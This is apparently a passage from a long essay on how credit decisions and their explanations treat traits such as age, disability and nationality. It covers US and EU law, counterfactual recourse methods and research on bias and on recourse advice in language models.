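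The rules on using age are stricter for loan officers than for scoring software. An officer who decides by judgement may not refuse the 27-year-old applicant because of age. The officer may use age only to interpret another relevant fact, for instance by recognising that a 27-year-old may have a short employment history because they have only just started work. If a lender combines a score with an officer's review, age can count directly only in the score. Lawmakers evidently trusted tested statistics about age more than an individual's hunches. That is reasonable for predicting defaults, but a careful 27-year-old can still receive a lower score because others of the same age repay badly.

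The rule changed in 2026, but not on this point. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July. They end liability for neutral practices that merely have unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The first affects age indirectly. Suppose a lender deducts points from everyone who applies at a branch instead of through an app, and most of those people are over 62. Under the new text, this breaks the rule only if the lender designed or applied the criterion intending to disadvantage them. Opponents have sued, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the changes and that written arguments will run into January 2027.

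### Changing the workplace instead of the worker

Under the medical model of disability, a disabled person's difficulties come from their body or mind, and the remedy is treatment. British activists developed the social model in the 1970s. They separated impairment, such as being unable to walk, from disability, which they defined as the disadvantage that society adds, for example by putting offices up a flight of stairs. By that definition, a lift can remove a disability without changing anyone's body.

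Suppose the invented applicant is deaf and earns 32,000 in a job without telephone calls. The same firm has a post at 40,000 for someone who can call customers. An adviser using the medical model might suggest a cochlear implant, a device fitted by surgery that gives some people useful hearing after months of practice. An adviser using the social model would want the firm to provide live captions. If either worked, the applicant could take the better post and earn the extra 8,000 a year that, together with a lower debt ratio, is enough for approval. With captions, the column recording that the applicant is deaf would not change.

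Reasonable accommodation law is based on the idea that workplaces can change. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer with at least fifteen staff must adapt the job to the known limitations of a qualified worker, unless this would cause the business undue hardship. Employers usually make the change only after the worker asks. An adviser that considered only the applicant's own features would miss accommodations such as captions, even though the applicant can ask for them. An employer need not drop a job's essential tasks, so it doesn't have to keep a customer service post open for someone who can't communicate with customers by any means.

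The sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who is disabled, has criticised the social model for saying too little about impairment. Pain and exhaustion continue even in the most accessible building. If the applicant had a condition that caused severe fatigue, captions or a lift would not let them work longer hours, and an adviser who blamed the workplace would be as unhelpful as one who blamed the worker. What can change depends on the impairment and the job, so a designer cannot classify disability as a whole as mutable or immutable.

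Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it does not by itself make someone worse off overall. It may rule out some good things and make others possible, as being male or female does. On the rival "bad difference" view, disabled people would be worse off because of their disability even in a society that treated them perfectly. Barnes relies heavily on the accounts of disabled people, many of whom say they value their lives as they are and don't wish to be otherwise.

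One objection is that people adapt to misfortune, so disabled people's contentment is little evidence that disability isn't bad for them. Barnes answers that this assumes disability is a misfortune, which is what the objection has to show. Nobody dismisses a gay person's contentment as adaptation unless they already think being gay is a misfortune. Critics also argue that if disability were a mere difference, causing it would not be wrong. She replies that it is generally wrong to make drastic changes to someone's body without their consent, whether or not the result is worse, and that the transition itself can be painful and difficult. This reply works well for adults but is less convincing about choices made before a child is born, when there is no settled life to disrupt.

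An adviser doesn't need to decide whether Barnes is right, because a deaf person may reasonably decline an implant, just as a would-be pilot may decline risky eye surgery. If a search treats hearing as an improvement worth an operation, its recommendations depend on one side of the dispute, even though nobody chose that side.

Whether someone is recorded as disabled also depends on the definition the record-keeper uses. Carolyn Cleveland lost her job after a stroke and received federal disability benefits on the basis that she was unable to work. She also sued her former employer, saying that she could have worked with accommodation. In *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that both claims could be true, because the benefits agency doesn't consider whether a person could work with accommodation. Software that read "disabled" in the agency's file as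 "cannot work" would have missed the possibility that she might have been able to work with accommodation.

The Court decided *Sutton v. United Air Lines* in the same year. An airline had rejected twin sisters as pilots because of their eyesight without glasses. The Court held that they were not disabled, because they saw normally with glasses. In 2008 Congress told courts to ignore most aids and treatments when deciding whether someone is disabled, although ordinary glasses still count. The applicant would therefore keep their protection even with a hearing aid that worked well.

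American credit law deals with disability mainly through income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't list disability among its forbidden grounds, though other statutes restrict banks. Regulation B forbids lenders to discount income because it comes from part-time work, or to count public assistance against an applicant merely because of its source. Lenders may still ask how long the assistance is likely to last. These rules give some protection to someone who works twenty hours a week because of an impairment, without requiring the applicant to disclose it.

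### Nationality and the consent of a state

A column headed "nationality" may hold a person's citizenship, immigration status or country of birth. A birthplace never changes, although its name can. Someone born in Prague in 1980 was born in Czechoslovakia, and software that checks entries against a list of present countries may reject that correct answer. People can acquire a second citizenship, lose their first or end up with none. Soviet citizens lost theirs when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, even if they never moved.

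People can naturalise, but only if a government approves. A permanent resident of the United States usually has to wait five years, apply, and pass English and civics tests before the government decides. "Actionable" is therefore too strong a label for citizenship, and "immutable", which *ElliCE* applies to foreign-worker status, is wrong. A designer could treat the application as an action with a long delay and an uncertain outcome.

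The Supreme Court of Canada considered this mixture of choice and dependence in *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989). Mark Andrews, a British citizen living permanently in Canada, met every requirement for practising law in the province except Canadian citizenship, and the Court struck that requirement down. Justice La Forest, whose later opinion in *Egan* protected traits that people can change only through unacceptable sacrifice, called citizenship "at least temporarily, a characteristic of personhood not alterable by conscious action". Andrews could expect to become Canadian after three years' residence, but he could not become a citizen in time to start work when he wanted to.

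Under La Forest's phrase, whether a trait is immutable depends on the period being considered. For a loan decision this week, citizenship is as fixed as birthplace, but for a plan covering the next ten years it may not be. Two dissenting judges thought a three-year wait was reasonable, given a lawyer's role in Canadian government and law. Justice Bertha Wilson, writing for three of the majority, relied more on noncitizens' lack of political power than on whether Andrews could change his citizenship. Noncitizens can't vote, so politicians can safely ignore them, and this would be true however quickly they could naturalise.

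In *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar points out that nearly everyone receives their first citizenship at birth, because of where they were born or who their parents are. She compares citizenship of a rich country to inherited property, since parents pass on security, schools and opportunities that their children did nothing to earn. Most societies tax or limit large inheritances, but they let citizenship pass down indefinitely. She proposes a levy on wealthy countries' birthright advantage to benefit people born elsewhere, and a rule granting citizenship to people with a real connection to a country.

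Critics can object that citizenship isn't much like property, because nobody can sell it and it brings duties as well as benefits. Her central point, that nobody earns their first nationality, doesn't depend on the analogy. If the invented applicant arrived from a poor country at 25, a short credit record and a modest income may partly reflect where they were born, and naturalising wouldn't make up for the missing years.

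A nationality column might record national origin or immigration status, and Regulation B treats the two differently. A lender may not consider national origin, but it may consider immigration status, because that can affect its ability to collect the debt. For example, the CFPB says a lender may distinguish a long-settled permanent resident from a student on a temporary visa. It adds that refusing someone credit for not being a U.S. citizen is not automatically national origin discrimination, though a separate civil rights statute may forbid a blanket refusal of noncitizens.

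Concern about collecting debts supports a narrower test than citizenship, such as whether the applicant's visa will expire before the loan is repaid. Suppose the visa expires in fourteen months and the loan would run for thirty-six. The lender has reason to worry, and the applicant can respond by borrowing less over twelve months or seeking a visa extension. Software that stores only "foreign" can't distinguish this applicant from a permanent resident or offer either of them useful advice.

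| Trait | What may the record refer to? | Can it change? | In which direction? | Whose act changes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Body, identity, legal status or an earlier entry | Sex at birth cannot; some bodily traits, legal status and entries can; identity sometimes does | Either way, where the law and the body allow | The person and doctors for the body; a state for legal status; the record keeper for the entry; nobody at will for identity |
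| Age | Years since birth, by a given method of counting | Yes, though the date of birth cannot | Up by one a year; a correction or a new method can lower the recorded number | Nobody's for age itself; a state or record keeper for the number |
| Disability | An impairment, a barrier at work or entitlement to a benefit | Often | Either way, and some conditions come and go | Often nobody's for the impairment, sometimes the person and doctors; the employer for the barrier; an agency for the benefit |
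| Nationality | Citizenship, immigration status or birthplace | Citizenship and status can; birthplace cannot | People can gain, lose or hold several citizenships | A state, usually after the person applies |

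## Whether explanations should mention features a person cannot change

Telling a refused loan applicant "You were too young" is useless as advice, but it may be the only way they learn that the lender considers age. For example, a hypothetical lender could truthfully say that either an income of 44,750 or an age of 44 would have been enough. If it mentions only income, the applicant may never learn of possible grounds for a complaint.

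Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank refusing a loan to a 65-year-old. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. Age carried the most weight in the decision. An explanation that mentions only debt and income shows the applicant how to get approved, but it leaves out the main reason for the refusal. In the United States, it might also hide a breach of the law, because lenders may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over in a credit score.

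Some critics compare explanations that mention only features a person can change to a landlord's excuse. In their example, a fire spreads through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials that broke safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had put fountains along the walls instead of furniture and books. That answer names something the tenants could have done, but it draws attention away from whoever was at fault. The comparison is unfair to the many lenders who have done nothing wrong in refusing a loan. But a refused applicant can't tell whether the lender did something wrong without knowing the reason for the refusal.

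### Denial notices in the United States

American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, explain that Regulation B requires lenders to include every factor that was a principal reason. In practice, lenders list up to four reasons. The three changes made to the regulation in 2026 do not concern these notices.

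The regulation doesn't define "principal reason", but its official commentary suggests two ways to find one. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants. The principal reasons are the features on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Neither method depends on whether the applicant can change the feature.

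Suppose the invented lender uses the first method:

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Missed payments | −1.00 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| Income | 1.28 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| Debt ratio | −0.60 | −0.74 | None |

The notice would list age, then missed payments, then income. The applicant can't act on the first two, which are the main reasons for the refusal. The easiest plan for this applicant was to raise their income and cut their debt ratio, but the notice would not list the debt ratio because the applicant's ratio is better than average. The lender therefore can't write one short list that both explains the refusal and tells the applicant what to change.

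The notice doesn't have to explain much either. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If "age" alone is also enough, a refused 27-year-old could guess what it meant, but a refused 50-year-old could not. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want lenders to give the main reason first, though they acknowledge that philosophers have not settled how to separate the core of an explanation from its less important parts. The main reason can also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. If the average applicant was 34 and had missed 1.2 payments, the second method would put missed payments first, with a shortfall of 0.40, and age second, with 0.21.

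### What the EU court said about varying a person's data

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

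The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that this gives them a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. The court added that the Austrian judges hearing the case could accept a statement of how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result.

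The judgment doesn't specify whether this covers data that the person cannot change. The question matters in practice because an expert appointed by the Austrian court had given date of birth and sex as examples of data the agency should disclose if it had used them.

The passage is better read as covering such data. It refers to the data the system took into account, without limiting them to data the person could change. The court also said the right's main purpose is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, and someone contesting a decision needs to know about age or sex at least as much as about income. People must also be able to understand which of their data the system used. If the invented lender told the applicant only about income, it would not have explained the procedure it actually applied.

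The need to be brief can't justify leaving out age in particular, because "at 44 you would have qualified" is no longer than "at 44,750 you would have qualified". A lender could still argue, with some force, that one well-chosen variation is easier to understand than four, since the court did want explanations to be short. It could also argue that the passage describes what a court may accept rather than what every company must provide.

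The lender also cannot withhold its use of age just by calling it a trade secret. The court held that a company making such a claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision". The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including assessments of creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score. "Main elements" sounds closer to the American principal reasons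 than to advice, and it doesn't exclude age.

The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. Amendments made in 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives both dates. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponed requirements are those in the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it isn't among them, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

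Lenders can still argue for waiting. One of the postponed sections contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could say that no credit score has that status yet. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring. Lenders with older software can also cite a transitional rule that applies the Act to existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. Until a court decides these points, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about a fully automated refusal.

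### Assumptions behind a short list

Barocas and colleagues argue that any explanation that picks out a few features depends on assumptions about the person's life, which lenders seldom state. A lender who tells an applicant to "increase your income" assumes that the applicant knows how and that nothing else will change as a result. But taking a better-paid job resets the applicant's length of employment. An applicant who doesn't know that the lender considers length of employment may follow the advice and still be refused, so people sometimes need to know about features they should leave alone.

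Features that nobody can change may also matter to a person's plans. If the invented applicant knew that this lender gives 0.03 points for each year of age, they could look for a lender that ignores age, which might be easier than earning another 8,000 a year. Advice that covers only changes to the person's own features would not include applying elsewhere. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that people can plan better when they know which possibilities are closed to them.

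Any search for the smallest change also needs a way to compare features. Software usually compares them by how widely each one varies in the lender's data, which doesn't measure how hard a change would be for a particular person. One lender might treat a year of employment as equal to $5,000 of income and another as equal to $10,000, so the same person could get different explanations from each.

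Barocas and colleagues think that how hard a feature is for the person to change would be a more sensible measure, but that lenders should use it differently when giving advice than when giving reasons. Advice should highlight features that are easy to change. In a list of reasons, features that are hard or impossible to change "may be precisely the ones that should be highlighted". A method designed to find the easiest change could conceal that a decision depended mostly on race, and could even lead the person to believe they were refused because of something they could control.

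To know whether someone would find it easier to get a raise or reduce their debt, a lender would have to ask about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox", because the lender has to intrude on people's lives to give them advice that respects their choices. The lender may also use what it learns for its own benefit. For example, it could tell someone who would accept only a low interest rate how to qualify for a high one, without mentioning that a different change would earn them the low one.

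Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when a company picks the most convenient of the many true counterfactuals about a refusal. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result. Barocas and colleagues propose that the law at least require lenders to disclose how they choose what to mention. Disclosure would help most if lenders had to fix their method in advance, because they could no longer choose after seeing the options. Barocas and colleagues also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

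### Scoring features by whether a change would work

Lenders often choose the reasons in their notices with software that measures how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, do this without distinguishing features a person can change from those they cannot. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for similar profiles and uses that model's weights as the contributions.

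Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a score for lenders that want their explanations to work as advice. It measures the share of permitted changes to a feature that would lead to approval. To calculate it for one feature, the software does the following:

1. It lists the permitted changes to that feature, or takes a random sample if there are too many.
2. It works out what else must change as a result. Three more years of account history, for example, make the person three years older.
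3. It runs the lender's model on each resulting profile.
4. It divides the number of approvals by the number of profiles.

In symbols, the score of feature j for a person with profile x is

μ_j(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approval | a in A_j(x))

where f is the lender's model and A_j(x) is the set of permitted changes that begin with feature j, including their effects on other features.

In the paper's example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or with none, but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor also leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age has no permitted changes, so it scores 0.

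The invented applicant shows a limitation of the method. Under the limits assumed earlier, they can qualify only by raising their income and cutting their debt ratio together, so every feature scores 0. Cheon and colleagues recognise this problem and say that when every score is 0, either the refusal is a fixed prediction or the person has to change several features at once, and that the lender must find out which.

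The score also depends on the limits the designer sets. Suppose income could rise by up to 16,000, in steps of 1,000, with the debt ratio unchanged. Four of the sixteen steps would bring income above 44,750, so income would score 0.25. If the limit were 20,000, eight of the twenty steps would work and the score would be 0.40. Income would look more promising because the designer allowed larger raises, even though the applicant's prospects hadn't improved. The basic score treats every permitted change as equally likely, but Cheon and colleagues describe a version that accounts for difficulty.

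### How often the standard lists would have helped

Cheon and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on records of home equity loans (loans secured on a person's house), German Credit and Give Me Some Credit. For each person whom a model refused, they listed the four features with the highest scores. They called a feature responsive if at least one permitted change to it alone would reverse the refusal. These are the results when the lender's model was a logistic regression:

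| | Home equity loans | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused people who could qualify by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Refused people who would have to change two or more | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Refused people with no way to qualify | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| SHAP lists with no responsive feature | 77.3% | 100% | 46.8% |
| The same, after removing immutable features | 70.3% | 65.1% | 33.1% |

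LIME did worse than SHAP on two of the three data sets, and 92.7% of its lists for home equity loans contained no responsive feature.

Part of this failure was unavoidable, because only 41% of the people refused a home equity loan had any responsive feature to list. Among people who had a responsive feature, SHAP's lists included at least one for just over half of those refused a home equity loan, about three-quarters of those in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, and none of those in German Credit.

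The German result depends heavily on which features are labeled changeable. Cheon and colleagues labeled only 9 of the 36 that way. They treated the size and length of the loan as fixed, although *ElliCE* lets the length change and many applicants could ask to borrow less. If SHAP often listed those two features, some of its apparent failures would disappear if they were labeled changeable.

Removing immutable features before making the lists helped only partly. SHAP's lists then included a responsive feature for about 72% of the people who had one in the home equity data, 47% in German Credit and 92% in Give Me Some Credit. But 99.8% of the home equity lists still contained at least one feature that would not have helped. A feature that people can generally change may not help a particular person.

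Naming a responsive feature may not be enough either, because American notices needn't specify how far or in which direction it should change. In a further test on Give Me Some Credit, a more complex model refused someone with a monthly income of 4,100. If only their income changed, they would have qualified only by earning at least 581 less. If a notice had listed "income" as the reason, this person would surely have tried to earn more. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic for a real credit model to learn such a pattern. They may be right about real lenders, since this model was experimental, but the test shows that ordinary training can produce the pattern.

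The experiments measured whether a list would help someone qualify, which isn't what a list of reasons is for. Their figures therefore don't show that SHAP gave false reasons. In the invented lender's notice, age and missed payments would count as failures by this measure, although they were the main reasons for the refusal.

### Separate reasons from advice

Responsiveness scores never highlight age if the designer has labelled it immutable. Cheon and colleagues give the example of a model that rejects everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. Every feature scores 0 for these people, because saving more wouldn't help and they can't become younger. For fixed predictions like these, the paper suggests that the lender could withhold the explanation and notify its developers or a regulator. This spares people misleading advice but leaves them with no explanation, even though age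 alone decided the outcome. An American lender could not lawfully do this, because it must still give its reasons.

Cheon and colleagues reply that audits and less discriminatory models are better ways to deal with discrimination. Audits can find patterns that no single refusal letter reveals, but a person who wants to complain about their own refusal needs to know the reason for it, whether or not anyone has audited the lender.

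The better remedy is to give reasons and advice separately. The lender should choose the reasons without looking at the mutability labels, and use the labels only for the advice. For the invented applicant, the reasons would be age, missed payments and income, with a note that the same application from a 44-year-old would have succeeded. The advice would be to raise income to 40,000 and cut the debt ratio to 20%, or to wait a year without missing another payment. The lender could then tell the applicant that age counted without first having to decide whether age is immutable.

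Two lists reveal more about the model than one, and Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist explanations that would let outsiders reconstruct it. That risk is grounds for limiting how many alternatives each applicant can explore, but weak grounds for hiding a principal reason. A more serious weakness is that a list of reasons includes only the features the model uses. If the lender used the bank account proxy instead of age, the notice would mention the account and the applicant might never think of age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh expect explanations aimed at understanding to uncover bias even when it works through proxies, but one person's explanation usually can't do that, because detecting a proxy requires comparing many people.

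When no permitted change would work, the advice section should state that plainly. The applicant who cares for a parent can reach only 0.79, so advising them to cut their debts would waste their effort. The section should use the wording "nothing you can do now would change this decision" rather than "you will not qualify", because this applicant will qualify in a year just by waiting, given the payment dates assumed earlier.

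Whether the lender can truthfully say that nothing would help depends on which changes it rules out. Cheon and colleagues rule out only changes they regard as indisputably impossible, such as becoming younger. If none of the remaining changes would work, the person almost certainly has no way to qualify. Some changes that would work, however, will be too hard for a particular person. A lender could therefore rule out only impossible changes when deciding whether to tell someone that nothing would help, but rule out more when choosing what to recommend.

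## Language models, which have no fixed list of features

Scoring software takes a profile with named entries, so a designer can lock the entry for age, but a language model takes free text. The invented applicant might write to a lender's chatbot: "I'm 27, my mum can't be left alone, and two payments slipped. What can I do?" The message isn't sorted into features, and nothing in it marks age as fixed or rules out a suggestion to leave the mother alone. The model has to determine what to treat as fixed each time it replies, and the result may change if the applicant rephrases the question.

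Text also reveals traits that the writer never states. A first name suggests gender and often ethnicity, and dialect can suggest race. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English, even though the texts didn't mention race. Auditors who use different cues for the same trait can reach inconsistent conclusions about a model, according to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026).

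Text has no gender column that software can drop, so removing a trait means rewriting the text, which can leave clues such as pronouns behind. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) told GPT-4.1 to ignore a person's race and gender and let it send questions to a fresh copy of itself. Its messages to the copy never stated either trait, but a third of them contained pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

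### Explanations of denied requests

Arunkumar tested whether explanations written by language models would help people whose requests were denied under a set of rules. Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Four govern access to documents, code and computing resources, and three determine who qualifies for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty models, from small open ones to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, read the rules, the request and the denial, and wrote a total of 141,750 explanations of the denials.

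In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, mentioned only the assets. That was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. When several reasons are each enough for a denial and share no facts, an explanation that names only one of them fails this test. Similarly, if the invented applicant can raise their income by at most 8,000, "your income is too low" is a true reason for the refusal, but acting on it brings the score only to 0.81.

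For denials with several reasons, the five strongest commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, while the eleven smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. Performance fell as the number of reasons grew. With four or more separate reasons, the strongest models averaged 84% and the smallest averaged 12%.

Checking whether an explanation is correct doesn't catch this failure. Arunkumar had three language models rate the explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly, and those ratings hardly separated explanations that would help from those that wouldn't. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna rated a valid explanation above an invalid one about 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

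Asking the models directly for advice helped surprisingly little. When three small models were instructed to tell the person exactly what would need to change, more than 80% of their replies proposed a usable change, but making those changes reversed the denial in only 17% to 21% of cases. Asking models to name every rule behind the denial worked better, and giving them a complete list of reasons computed from the rules worked best. With that list, the three small models averaged 95% on recourse validity, up from between 23% and 40%. A lender that has the scoring formula should therefore calculate the options and use the chatbot only to put them into words.

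A stricter measure also holds fixed any feature that "a requester cannot reasonably be told to change". Arunkumar chose these features from the regulations:

| Programme | Features held fixed |
|---|---|
| Food assistance | Citizenship or immigration status; being 60 or over, or disabled |
| Student aid | Citizenship or immigration status; already having a bachelor's degree |
| Public housing | Immigration status; a conviction for making methamphetamine; lifetime registration as a sex offender |

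An earlier eviction over drugs counts as changeable in the housing rules, because the resulting bar on housing lapses after three years and has an exception for rehabilitation. But Arunkumar treats age as fixed in the food assistance rules, even though a 59-year-old might benefit from knowing that other income rules apply at 60.

With these features fixed, no permitted change would reverse 45% of the multiple-reason denials for food assistance, 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for housing. These are shares of all combinations of facts the programs allow, so they don't show how often real applicants have no way to qualify. The strongest models scored 96% for student aid and 98% for housing on the few sampled cases where a permitted change existed. Arunkumar didn't measure whether models tell applicants who have no such change that nothing they can do would help.

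### A language model inside a search

One way to keep a language model from recommending impossible changes is to check its proposals with ordinary software. Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, built a system that works like this:

1. The language model reads a refused person's profile, a list of editable and immutable fields, and a record of earlier attempts.
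2. It proposes up to five sets of edits.
3. A separate program rejects any set that edits an immutable field or breaks another limit.
4. The model that refused the person evaluates each remaining profile.
5. The search continues from the more promising profiles.

The prompt also forbids edits to immutable fields, but the protection doesn't depend on the language model following this instruction, because a forbidden edit never reaches step 4.

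Tabei tried the system on 400 profiles from four data sets, calling the language model 30 times for each. It found an average of 75 distinct approved profiles per person, compared with 21 for DiCE, an established program that doesn't use a language model. But DiCE's suggestions changed about two features, while those from Tabei's system changed about four. DiCE was also faster, taking one second per person instead of nearly four minutes. Few applicants need 75 options, so the shorter list of simpler changes may well be more useful.

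The checker also enforces only the labels it is given. Tabei made sex, race and native country immutable in the American census records, but only sex in the Taiwanese credit-card records. Neither list includes marital status, so the search could recommend a divorce.

This method still needs data in columns. A lender could use software to extract an applicant's income, debts and payments from their message to the chatbot, then check every proposed change to those values. But the check would not cover the sentence that presents the change. "Income up by 8,000" could pass, and the chatbot could then write "perhaps your mother could move into a home so that you can work more hours".

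### Changing one trait in a prompt

Most researchers who study how language models treat personal traits change a trait in the prompt and compare the answers. An influential early example is *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. They then varied the person's age from 20 to 100, along with three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. In another version, they replaced the stated race and gender with a name.

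Their score compares each group with a white man of 60. If p is the probability that the model answers "yes", then

score = log(p / (1 − p)) for the group − log(p / (1 − p)) for the white man of 60

A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and of being non-binary were smaller when the prompt gave only a name. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal removed much of the difference.

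Christian and Mazor later found that in 91% of the groups of these prompts that were meant to differ only by race, other wording also varied. One prompt called a 60-year-old white woman who wanted to join the army "elderly", while another called a Black woman of the same age "young". Such differences could raise or lower a group's score regardless of how the model responded to race.

Age caused a further problem because a written life story stops making sense if only the age changes, whereas the invented lender's formula accepts any age with any history. The prompts included a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher with many years as an insurance customer, and a 100-year-old army recruit of "great potential". Christian and Mazor dropped age from their own tests because they couldn't separate unfair differences from reasonable or legally required ones.

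They rewrote 65 of the decisions so that only race, gender and the matching grammar varied. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, both favoured Black people. Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced the differences between groups but moved the answers further from those the models gave when the description omitted both traits. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from those answers, in the same log units as Tamkin and colleagues' score, rose from 3.85 to 4.64, and to 9.24 when the prompt asked what the model would have decided if it hadn't known the person's race or gender. Showing each model the answer of a copy that had never seen the traits worked much better. A lender that wants its chatbot to disregard age should therefore remove age from the text rather than tell the chatbot to ignore it.

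Even a careful swap may measure a model's sensitivity to wording rather than to the feature being swapped. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning altered nearly as many answers (14.1%).

Yang and colleagues repeated the test by Tamkin and colleagues on two Llama 3.1 models, adding paraphrases for comparison. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's score by 1.00 on average. Yet the researchers could not reliably distinguish the effect of any of the 14 changes of age, race or gender from the effect of a paraphrase of similar length. This doesn't show that the models are unbiased, because the comparison measured how far answers moved, not whether they moved consistently in one direction.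 A consistent shift in favour of one group matters more than random shifts of the same size. Yang and colleagues did test for direction in a task that matched short biographies to occupations, and there they found clear gender bias.

Other experiments in 2026 found effects in particular uses:

- *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favour female and Black job candidates and penalise disabled ones. Alignment, the further training meant to make a model behave as people want, strengthens these effects.
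- *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) had GPT-4o judge how well advertisements suited search queries. Two loan advertisements got better ratings when the query mentioned a man. The results for age depended on which words described it.

The hiring result is a reason not to test only for race and gender bias. A lender that found that its chatbot treated women and Black applicants favorably could wrongly conclude that it didn't disadvantage disabled applicants.

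Advice is harder to test than a yes-or-no decision because two free-text answers rarely match word for word. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) puts introductions such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before identical requests for advice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes training models to behave similarly when only the demographic wording changes, without requiring identical text. This requires someone to decide which differences in behaviour are acceptable.

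### When the same answer is wrong

Suppose two people, aged 61 and 62, ask a chatbot whether an American lender's scoring system may count their age against them. The correct answers differ because the law's special protection starts at 62, so a test that required the same answer for both would penalise a model for answering correctly.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. Half of each set calls for distinguishing between groups, and the other half calls for treating them alike. In one question, a shop bans headwear, and the model must say what the shop might refuse to let an interviewee wear. The expected answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because American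 employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

They report two measures. "Difference awareness" is how often the model picks the right group when a question calls for a distinction. "Contextual awareness" counts those correct distinctions together with the ones the model draws where it should treat groups alike, and gives the share that are correct. A model that always distinguishes can score well on the first measure but not the second.

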